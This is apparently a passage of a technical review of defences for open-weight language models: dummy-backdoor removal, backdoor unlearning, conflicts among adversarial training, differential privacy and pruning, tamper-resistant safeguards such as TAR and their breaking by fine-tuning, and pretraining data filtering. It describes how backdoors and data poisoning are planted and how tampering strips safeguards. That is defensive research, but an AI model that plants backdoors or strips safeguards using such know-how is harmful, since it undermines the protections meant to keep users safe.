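Two studies from 2026 use a backdoor to remove others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared how different triggers change a model's activations. When two backdoors had the same goal, such as getting harmful requests answered, the changes in the middle and later layers were similar, even if one trigger was a word and the other a writing style. The similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and, in many cases, 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, where 1 means the changes have the same direction.

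In this method, the defender plants a dummy backdoor that has a known trigger and is meant to cause the same behavior as the suspected one, then fine-tunes the model to behave properly when the dummy trigger appears. If the two backdoors rely on the same mechanisms inside the model, the fine-tuning should disable the suspected one too.

They compared it with other treatments on Llama 3.1 8B, using backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. The figures are attack success rates for three kinds of unknown trigger, and the last column gives the range of MT-Bench scores.

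| Treatment | Nonsense string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Refusal training | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Storing weights at 4-bit precision | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

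The row for refusal training is the important comparison, because the last stage of the dummy method also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training on its own left much more of the backdoor in place, so planting the dummy first does make a difference. BEEAR's good result on the nonsense string came with an MT-Bench score of 1.6 out of 10, at which point the model is of little use to anyone. (The pruning here removed the smallest weights in a low-rank adapter. It was not a test of fine-pruning.)

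The dummy method worked about as well on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, where no unknown trigger succeeded more than 3% of the time afterwards. There were 99 test prompts, so a 1% rate means one successful attack. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. The method uses only a few hundred examples with the dummy trigger, so it needs negligible compute compared with pretraining.

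The main weakness is that the defender has to guess the attacker's goal. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. A defender could plant a dummy for every goal they can think of, but this would take more compute and might make the model less useful. Iwahana and colleagues have not tested this. They also did not test attackers who know about the method and design a backdoor that changes the activations in some other way. Deliberately teaching a model to answer harmful requests as a step towards making it safer is also uncomfortable, although the dummy trigger almost never worked after the final stage.

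Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing one backdoor can also remove others with different effects. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with up to eight backdoors each. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and checked whether the others still worked.

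Removing the German backdoor from Llama 3.1 8B also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Twenty steps of training on clean text without any trigger left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. (The backdoor that Souly and colleagues saw fade did so during a run of more than 1,700 steps.) The developers of the Gaperon models had inserted two language backdoors during pretraining, and removing one again removed the other. This is encouraging because poisoned web pages would also take effect during pretraining.

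However, the two backdoors that produced fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues did remove a backdoor that produced a fixed insult, but their dummy backdoor produced the same insult. In practice, a defender would not know the attacker's sentence, and Bouger and colleagues' results suggest that a dummy backdoor with a different sentence may not work.

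They also found a measure that predicts when removing one backdoor will disable another. If removing backdoor A changes the model's activations in nearly the same places and by nearly the same amounts as removing backdoor B would, B usually stops working too. The rank correlation between the distance separating these two sets of changes and B's remaining success rate was about 0.7 in the Gaperon models and around 0.9 in the others. The measure helps explain the results, but a defender cannot compute it for an unknown backdoor because it requires that backdoor's trigger.

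Removal also took little compute, at 20 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each. If a defender has to plant the backdoor first, as Bouger and colleagues did in 50 steps, treating an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, less than a thousandth of one per cent of Qwen3-8B's pretraining compute. Removal changed benchmark scores by less than a point in most cases, but the planting stage lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 74.7% to 70.0%. Training on the same clean text without removing anything gave nearly the same score, so Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the additional pretraining rather than the backdoors. A defender who used this method would still see that drop unless they found training data that did less harm.

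All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd trio of words. A small test with a row of owl emojis as one of the triggers gave mixed results. Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker who has read their work could design a backdoor that requires unusual changes to remove, so that removing other backdoors would not affect it.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could measure success by trying it again after the treatment. A user who treats a downloaded model for an unknown backdoor can't do this. They can measure how the treatment changed the model's benchmark scores and refusals, and they can scan it again, but a scanner that found nothing before the treatment will probably find nothing afterwards, whether or not the backdoor is gone.

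## Experiments on combining the protections

A developer who made all three protections standard would apply them to the same weights, so one could undo or strengthen another. Most experiments on these interactions use small image classifiers. They show which problems can occur but don't measure how often they would occur in a chat model.

### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed the side effects of many machine-learning defences and conjectured that most of these effects come from overfitting and memorisation. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorisation here is used in Feldman's broad sense, which covers labels as well as text. A defence that changes either one also changes how well other attacks work.

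Membership inference, which identifies training records, is easier when a model treats those records differently from new ones. Adversarial training widens that difference, so it should make membership inference easier, while differential privacy narrows it and should make membership inference harder. Adversarial training also increases the distance from the training examples to the decision boundary, where a classifier's answer changes. Differentially private training reduces that distance, which suggests that private models are easier to fool with altered inputs.

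These are correlations, mostly from classifiers, and the scheme shares too few factors with poisoning to predict much about it. The review also describes how, when a developer cleans training data by removing unusual records and then retrains the model, it memorises other records instead, and those become easier to identify.

### Adversarial training makes training data easier to identify

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested membership inference attacks on image classifiers trained with six robust methods. All six methods leaked more information about which images were in the training set than ordinary training did. The table shows the results for PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Random guessing about whether an image was in the training set would be correct 50% of the time.

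| Attack budget in training | Clean test images | Attacked training images | Attacked test images | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (attacked with a budget of 8) | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 91.2% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

The leak occurs because the model's robustness does not generalise. At a budget of 8, the model withstands attacks on nearly all of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Someone who alters an image slightly and checks the model's confidence in the right label can therefore make a good guess about whether it was in the training set. Using a smaller budget reduces the leak, as does attacking only half of the training images (67.2%).

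Differential privacy limits this leak, but a typical ε does not rule it out. At ε = 2, the guarantee still allows membership inference to be right up to 88% of the time. Ruling out the 75.7% accuracy that Song and colleagues measured would require an ε below about 1.1.

Song and colleagues tested no language models, where the leak may well be smaller. They attacked the training images themselves, whereas methods such as CAT attack only a small set of harmful requests, which seldom contain personal data. The smaller leak is an inference from how the methods work, not a measured result.

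### Private training can raise or lower robustness

Several researchers have found that image models trained with differential privacy are easier to fool with adversarial examples than ordinary ones. Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that poor training settings caused much of this weakness. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 2, without adversarial training, and changed only the learning rate. They then attacked the classifiers using PGD with a perturbation budget of 2, a quarter of the usual size.

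| Learning rate | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| 1/16 | 91.8% | 78.9% |
| 1/4 | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |

Every model in the table has the same privacy guarantee. A developer who chose the learning rate with the highest clean accuracy would pick the last row and get the least robust model. The most robust private model was slightly more accurate under attack than the best ordinary one (81.0% against 79.6%) but about five points less accurate on clean images.

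Bu and Zhang also show how clipping can help a simple linear classifier. In their example, one class is tightly clustered and the other is widely scattered. The scattered class produces larger gradients, which in ordinary training push the boundary close to the tight cluster, so a small change to an input in that cluster is enough to move it across. Clipping gives every example about the same influence, so the boundary settles further from the cluster.

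However, DP-SGD can also produce gradients that are useless to an attacker without making the model robust. Duddu and colleagues (2023) warn that such a model looks safe under attacks that follow gradients, like PGD, but still fails against attacks that do not. The PGD figures in the table are not enough to rule this out.

### Training for robustness and privacy together

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, combined the two methods in one training run. They trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits in four ways and measured accuracy on clean images:

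| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without differential privacy | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| With differential privacy (ε = 3.8) | 96.1% | 94.4% |

Adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy in ordinary models, but in models trained with differential privacy it raised the error rate from 3.9% to 5.6%. It still made the private models more robust, but by less than it did the ordinary ones, and this gap was larger on CIFAR-10.

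They trace part of the difficulty to the shape of the loss. In a simplified problem with two separable classes, the curvature of the loss at the best solution is

curvature = attack budget / (2 × length of the weight vector)

A larger attack budget raises the curvature directly, while clipping raises it indirectly by keeping the weights small. If the budget doubles and the norm of the weights halves, the curvature quadruples. Thousands of small MNIST classifiers showed the expected pattern, and those with sharper loss tended to do worse on new images.

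Other researchers have changed the training procedure so that adversarial training and DP-SGD interfere less. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) describe one approach in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. It averages the gradients of several altered copies of an example before clipping, so that the copies together count as one record. They did not test the combination themselves, and left language models to future work.

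### Differential privacy as a defence against poisoning

If no single record can change a model much, a single poisoned record cannot either. The group privacy rule extends this to k poisoned records. Ignoring δ,

chance of the attacker's behaviour ≤ e^(kε) × chance of it without poison

Suppose the behaviour would appear by accident in one training run in a million. At ε = 2, one poisoned record raises the upper limit on that probability to about seven in a million, and three raise it to 0.04%. Seven raise it above 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to poison a pretraining run in their experiments. Keeping the limit below 1% against that many would require an ε below 0.04, even if each document counted as one record.

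*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) found in experiments that private learners resist a few poisoned examples but become vulnerable once there are enough, although the attacks it tried did less damage than the theory allows. The extra protection may come from the way DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that Hong and colleagues found that poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients that point in unusual directions. Clipping shortens these gradients, and noise makes the difference in direction less distinct.

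*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports that Jagielski and Oprea reject the idea that differential privacy itself defends against poisoning. Duddu and colleagues (2023) cite evidence for a similar objection, that the choice of clipping threshold and noise level explains the improved resistance. If this is right, a small ε does not indicate that a model resists poisoning. A developer might also get much of the resistance from clipping with a little noise, at an ε too large to protect privacy.

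The results on backdoors are weaker still. The same 2023 paper describes an early test in which DP-SGD gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks but did poorly against backdoors. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a review of training spread over many devices, mentions backdoors built on rare inputs that got past differential privacy. On CIFAR-10, *Witches' Brew* (2020) found that holding a poisoning attack's success below 15% required so much noise that accuracy on clean images fell by more than 20%.

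Differential privacy is more dependable against poisoning meant to expose other people's data. *Truth Serum* (2022) showed that poisoned examples can make a model leak more about the unpoisoned records in the same training set. The privacy guarantee fully covers this case because it holds for any training set, including a poisoned one.

In a related problem for language models, a backdoor in a downloaded model can expose the data that someone later uses to fine-tune it. The review *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues in which tampering with base models made membership inference on the fine-tuning data much more successful without hurting performance. The tests used fairly small models.

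*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested differential privacy against a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that lets an attacker extract fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD on 5,000 mathematics problems greatly reduced how much the attacker could extract. But the paper calls the defence far from practical because it reduces accuracy and adds training overhead.

### Removing backdoors can remove robustness

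Duddu and colleagues (2024) trained small image classifiers adversarially and then pruned them to remove backdoors. They used two datasets, one of clothing pictures and one of faces, which the classifiers sorted by age.

| Treatment | Accuracy under attack (clothing, faces) | Backdoor success (clothing, faces) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Adversarial training | 76.6%, 37.4% | Not reported |
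| Pruning | Not reported | 66.4%, 8.6% |
| Adversarial training, then pruning | 46.0%, 0% | 79.7%, 0% |

Pruning took away much of the robustness on clothing and all of it on faces. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose almost to the level of the unprotected models, which suggests that pruning had partly reversed the adversarial training. Changing the strength of either treatment did not help. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the same parameters store both the backdoor and what the model learned from attacked images. (The backdoor results on clothing varied so much between runs that the apparent rise from 66.4% to 79.7% may be chance.)

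Language models could have the same problem, since some of the backdoor removal methods Kim and colleagues compared also weakened refusals. But those models had only ordinary safety training, so the results do not show how backdoor removal affects the gains from R2D2 or latent adversarial training.

Duddu and colleagues (2024) found no earlier work that combined more than two defences of any kind. They tried several sets of three, but none contained adversarial training, differential privacy and backdoor removal together.

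### Running all three on one model

Private training has to be applied at the stage that uses the private data, which for pretraining data is the start. Duddu and colleagues (2024) call any defence applied afterwards "free", because later processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. This is true only if the later step does not use the private data. One of the backdoor treatments in their experiments fine-tunes the model on a clean tenth of the original training set, so after private training that step would need DP-SGD too.

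The pruning results suggest that backdoors should be removed before adversarial training. However, the adversarial training data may also be poisoned, and the training can hide any backdoor that remains, as in *Sleeper Agents*. A careful developer would therefore scan the model again at the end. If there were still a backdoor, the developer would have to remove it and then check that the model was still robust.

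When adversarial training and DP-SGD are combined in the same run, the privacy calculation still works if the attack on each example uses only that example and the current weights, because clipping then limits everything the example contributes. The calculation fails if the trainer searches for one attack string across a whole batch, since a single record can then influence the gradients of all the others. Attacks are also designed to raise the loss, which tends to lengthen gradients, so clipping may discard much of the training signal from the attacked examples.

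For each example, the extra compute for adversarial training and DP-SGD is roughly additive. Ten attack steps and an update take 46 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for ordinary training. If DP-SGD doubles the compute for the update, the total rises only to 52, because the attack steps need no clipping. But private training also needs larger batches, and every example in them has to be attacked. If differential privacy requires four times as many examples, the total becomes 4 × 52 = 208, or about 35 times ordinary training. Limiting adversarial training to a short fine-tuning run avoids most of this extra compute.

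Testing is the larger burden for a small team. After each of the three steps, the developer needs to recheck jailbreaks, memorisation, backdoors, general ability and over-refusal. Good settings are also harder to find, because the best learning rate for accuracy can be the worst for robustness, and every trial on private data uses up some of the privacy budget. Duddu and colleagues (2024) offer a quick rule for predicting conflicts from the order of the steps and the weaknesses each defence relies on. It was right for 27 of the 30 pairs they tested, but wrong for adversarial training followed by pruning.

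Many users then quantise the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, or merge it with another model. Neither step weakens the privacy guarantee for the original data, but a merged model may leak the other model's data or inherit its backdoors. Quantisation does not reliably remove backdoors. Most kept working after it in tests by Iwahana and colleagues, as did the privacy backdoors of Wen and colleagues. Jailbreak resistance has no guarantee that carries over to the altered weights, so the developer's test results apply only to the version tested.

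## How protections hold when independent testers retrain the model

Of the three protections, only differential privacy has a guarantee that survives retraining, because of the post-processing theorem. To protect refusals and other limits on harmful behaviour, researchers have extended adversarial training from hostile prompts to changes in the weights. They simulate hostile fine-tuning and train the model to stay safe after it. They reported strong resistance, but independent testers have mostly found much less.

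### Training against simulated tampering

The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to Llama 3 8B. It resembles the min-max formula for adversarial training, with the attacker changing the weights instead of the input. Nobody can search all possible changes to billions of weights, so TAR replaces the worst case with an average over simulated attacks:

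min over θ of λ₁ × E[ L_safe(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ × L_useful(θ)

Here θ is the released weights, and attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated fine-tuning run. L_safe is large when the retrained model is dangerous, and L_useful is large when the released model has lost ability. The two λ values set the balance between L_safe and L_useful.

The main version of TAR tries to keep a model from using knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking. It works as follows:

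1. Install an ordinary safeguard by fine-tuning the model until its activations on hazardous text point in random directions, while it still predicts harmless text well.
2. Run a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps, starting from the current weights.
3. At several points along the attack, compute the gradient that would make the attacked model safer.
4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and compute the gradient that keeps the model useful on harmless text. This includes a penalty if its activations drift from those it had after step 1.
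5. Add the two gradients, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, and use them to update the weights from before the attack.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a total of 750 updates, varying the attack.

Step 5 uses an approximation: the trainer computes the safety gradient at the attacked weights but applies it to the original ones. For example, if a model had a single weight of 2.0, the attack moved it to 5.0, and lowering it slightly from there would make the attacked model safer, the trainer would lower the original weight, perhaps to 1.9. An exact calculation would trace how all 64 attack steps depend on the starting point, which takes far too much memory for a large model.

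The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to predict hazardous text badly after an attack, it learned to disrupt only the first few attack steps, and the simulated attacker then recovered quickly. Training for high entropy, which means spreading predictions more evenly over all possible next tokens, worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the run.

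They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They measured general knowledge with the unrelated parts of MMLU. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Subject | General knowledge, without → with TAR | WMDP, no safeguard | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
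| Biology | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

In biology, attacks restored the score to an average of 61.3% against the best of four other methods but only 35.2% against TAR, a large improvement. However, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a heavy loss for a model that would otherwise score about 68%. A gentler setting of λ₁ looks like a better compromise because it kept the biology model's general knowledge score at 62.5%, while the average score after attacks rose only to 39.9%.

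TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The model's MT-Bench score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3. In the same test, the R2D2 model, whose training had made it resist searched prompts so well, gave in to 78.3% of jailbreaks once it had been fine-tuned. (R2D2 started from a different base model, so the comparison with TAR is loose.)

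Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs but do not say for how long. Each TAR update includes 64 attack steps. If the trainer also computes a safety gradient at every fourth step, as in their example, one update takes about as much compute as 81 ordinary ones, and the whole run equals about 61,000 ordinary updates. At an illustrative 65,000 tokens per ordinary update, the run would take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.01% of the compute for pretraining Qwen3-8B. As with other forms of adversarial training, the loss of ability is a bigger obstacle than the compute, although Tamirisa and colleagues expect TAR to be difficult to apply to larger models.

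### How the claim changed

The first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (the TAR paper) claimed resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps and tested 28 attacks. The published abstract claims only "hundreds of steps", and the current paper tests up to 26 attacks.

Two mistakes explain much of the change. First, the conversations meant to keep the model useful contained a good deal of the hazardous material, so training preserved some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress. Second, during testing, a fault in a widely used software library overrode the random settings that decide the order of the training examples, so the test attacks used only orders already used in TAR training. After correcting this, Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000.

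Even 500 steps is nearly eight times the length of the simulated attacks, so the training does generalise to some extent. Longer simulated attacks also gave longer resistance. But some kinds of fine-tuning overcame the protection much more easily than others. When one kind of attack broke an early version, adding it to the training cut its average success on the biology test from 58.7% to 29.7%. A developer can therefore patch a known weakness before release, but can't patch one that an attacker later finds in the released model.

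### Repeating the same tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested TAR again, along with RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. They used only the kind of attack each defence was meant to withstand and began by changing as little as possible.

Qi and colleagues ran each of the original attacks five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time. The original TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third restored the biology score to about 45%. All three results fell within the range that Qi and colleagues saw, so they were not wrong. But each attack's most successful run restored the score to more than 60%, close to the score of the model without TAR. Similarly, in two of three settings for RepNoise, the most successful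 of five attack runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

A defence that usually works can therefore offer little security. If an attack has a one-in-three chance of succeeding, an attacker who tries five times succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

and keeps only the run that worked. For the same reason, an average over many attacks is a poor measure of security. Of the 28 attacks in TAR's first biology evaluation, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same data, and the headline result was the average over all of them. An attacker would use whichever variation worked best.

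Using a standard training program instead of the original researchers' own code also made attacks on both defences more reliable. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on the biology test in the usual format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in ordinary chat format and read the full answers. The contaminated conversations probably account for this, since the problem disappeared in the corrected model. However, the corrected model was too sensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues tested it on a wider range of tasks and found that it had lost more ability than the original evaluation showed. It also answered some harmful questions that plain Llama 3 would have refused.

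Both methods aim to remove harmful information from the model, but the results cast doubt on whether they do. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on data with no hazardous content, and much of the suppressed ability came back. That data could not have taught the models the missing material, so the information must still have been in the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a better result when they fine-tuned TAR models on economics texts. The biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%, while the economics score improved by five points. So TAR sometimes survives harmless fine-tuning, but developers cannot rely on it to.

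Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the start of retraining unstable, with the first few updates so large that they damage the model. That would explain why some attacks fail. It would also explain why, when TAR blocks an attack, the retrained model tends to lose its general knowledge as well. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which means an honest user whose data includes some restricted material could end up with a broken model.

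### Two strategies and four templates

TAR is one of many such defences. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen in *A Few Steps Further* and sorted them by strategy. Twelve use what the paper calls anchoring, which is meant to block harmful learning. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the model learn harmful behaviour but is meant to make the model useless in the process.

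They found four templates for the loss that the developer minimises in the two strategies. In the table, L_align is the ordinary loss for a model that should be safe and useful, and L_harm is large when the model predicts harmful replies badly. L_useful means the same as in the TAR formula.

| Template | Loss | What it protects | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment | max over c in S of L_align(θ + c) + λ × L_useful(θ) | Safe behaviour after limited changes to weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
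| Information removal | L_align(θ) − β × L_harm(θ) + α × R(θ), where R penalises useful information in activations on harmful text | The scrambled activations present at release | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λ × R(θ′), where θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack and R penalises an unwanted result | The outcome of a short simulated attack | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP |
| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ), where L_couple ties harmful learning to loss of ability | A trained link between the two | SEAM, SDD |

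The fifteenth defence, KT-IPA, combines information removal with look-ahead. LoX does no training of its own, but amplifies the change that safety training has already made to the weights. It belongs with robust alignment only by analogy.

Developers can use the look-ahead template either to keep the model safe at θ′, after a simulated harmful step, or to make it break there. TAR trains the model to stay safe, while CTRAP trains it to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message after the simulated step. SDD also aims to break the model under attack, but does so by training it to respond to harmful requests with fluent answers about something else. In theory, an attacker who undoes that training should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

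Self-destruction is a limited protection because it ruins only the copy being retrained. The attacker still has the original download, so a failed attempt wastes some computing time but doesn't prevent another.

Each template also protects only against limited attacks, such as changes of a certain size or a simulated run of a certain length, and nothing enforces those limits after release. Enough further training may move the weights outside the region the developer prepared for. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that resistance would wear away if an attacker kept training.

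### Letting the attack continue

They tested the prediction on six of the defences: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each defence to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran three versions of an attack on every protected model, for 72 runs in total. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run, using the StrongREJECT score for harmfulness and 600 general questions for capability.

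In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In most runs, harmfulness started to climb at about the same stage as in the unprotected model, so the defences did little to delay the attack. With the most aggressive version of the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected one.

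The results behind the count of 72 out of 72 varied. The smallest rise was a negligible 0.022, and some attacks also damaged the model. Four results from the most aggressive version show the range.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 8B | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
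| VAA, Zephyr 7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a harmful model that was also more capable than the one the developer would have released. With CTRAP, which is meant to make a retrained model collapse, the attacked model lost about seven points of capability. VAA did much better. On Qwen3 the attacked model scored close to chance on capability, and on Zephyr the attack never made the model noticeably harmful.

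VAA trains a model to stay safe when its weights are changed, with extra emphasis on whichever group of safety examples the model currently handles worst. VAA on Zephyr is the only clear case in this study of a defence that held, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, Zephyr scored 0.664 without protection and 0.425 with VAA. If guessing would score about 0.25, VAA removed more than half of the model's score above chance. Few developers would release a model with that large a loss, and Zloczower and colleagues cannot say whether the protection would survive an even longer attack.

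Their experiment has other gaps. They ran each combination only once, which matters given what Qi and colleagues found about random variation. They did not test TAR, RepNoise or any other defence based on removing information. They also used a fixed attack that did not target the weaknesses of any particular defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better than they did.

### Searching for the strongest attack

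In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) searched for stronger attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of each kind on each model, and recorded the highest StrongREJECT score. A trial counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth, for example from 40% to 36%.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including TAR and latent adversarial training. Hossain and colleagues used the weights published by the defences' creators, so the testers cannot have applied the defences badly. The scores do not directly contradict TAR's best results, because TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and TAR was always better at restricting knowledge than at protecting refusals.

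Without the limit on lost capability, the search sometimes produced models that complied with everything and scored as very harmful but were too damaged to give much practical help. MMLU-Pro is only one measure of ability, but Hossain and colleagues checked it against four others, covering instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, each of the others did too in 79% to 89% of cases.

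In their tests, ordinary assistant training seemed to have opposite effects on tamper resistance in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, so a developer cannot assume that standard safety training makes a model harder to tamper with.

The worst-case scores from TamperBench are higher than the final scores in the experiment by Zloczower and colleagues, even for unprotected models. The scores are not strictly comparable because the two teams used different harmful requests. But the most successful of several hundred trials should be worse for the defender than one fixed attack, and an attacker can also run several hundred trials.

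Casper and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and reached a similar view. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other people test them, the best defences last for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and ordinary safety training or unlearning lasts for dozens. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning remain vulnerable to tampering that requires no training.

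### Leaving the knowledge out

The defences above try to suppress what the model has already learned, whereas filtering the pretraining data stops the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

O'Brien and colleagues filter the training data in two stages. The filter first searches every document for telling terms, which a language model listed from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set. A small classifier then checks the rest to determine which to remove. This takes little compute because the classifier doesn't process most of the data. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering used 0.83% as much compute as training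 the model, which is about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

They also tried a stricter filter that skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms. It discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. Neither filter measurably reduced the model's general knowledge outside biology.

A multiple-choice test can make a model seem to know more than it does. On the biology part of WMDP, always picking the longest answer gets 46%, while guessing randomly among the four options would get about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

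The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text. This is the more than tenfold advantage reported by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study. Filtering outperformed circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful text, and circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid both of those defences but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. This makes sense because retraining can uncover knowledge that a safeguard has hidden, but to add knowledge that was filtered out, an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

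O'Brien and colleagues did not compare filtering with TAR, which they considered too resource-intensive and delicate to run. They pointed to earlier tests in which TAR had held up poorly against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. They also went beyond filtering and trained models on false information about biological threats, but this did not help and often raised the models' scores on the hazard questions.

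O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information in a prompt. They used 1,000 questions that another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this until someone fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

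How much this matters depends on how useful a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but can search for it is to an attacker. A person who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. Experts search for technical information better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, so missing knowledge could still limit a model that has a search tool. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

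Filtering also works for only some kinds of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, it has worked for whole areas of science and engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. It is unclear whether it could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Like differential privacy for pretraining data, filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who finds a mistake in the filter may have to retrain the model from scratch. The models in this experiment were also small and deliberately undertrained by current standards, and a larger model might infer more from the remaining data.

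### What a delay is worth

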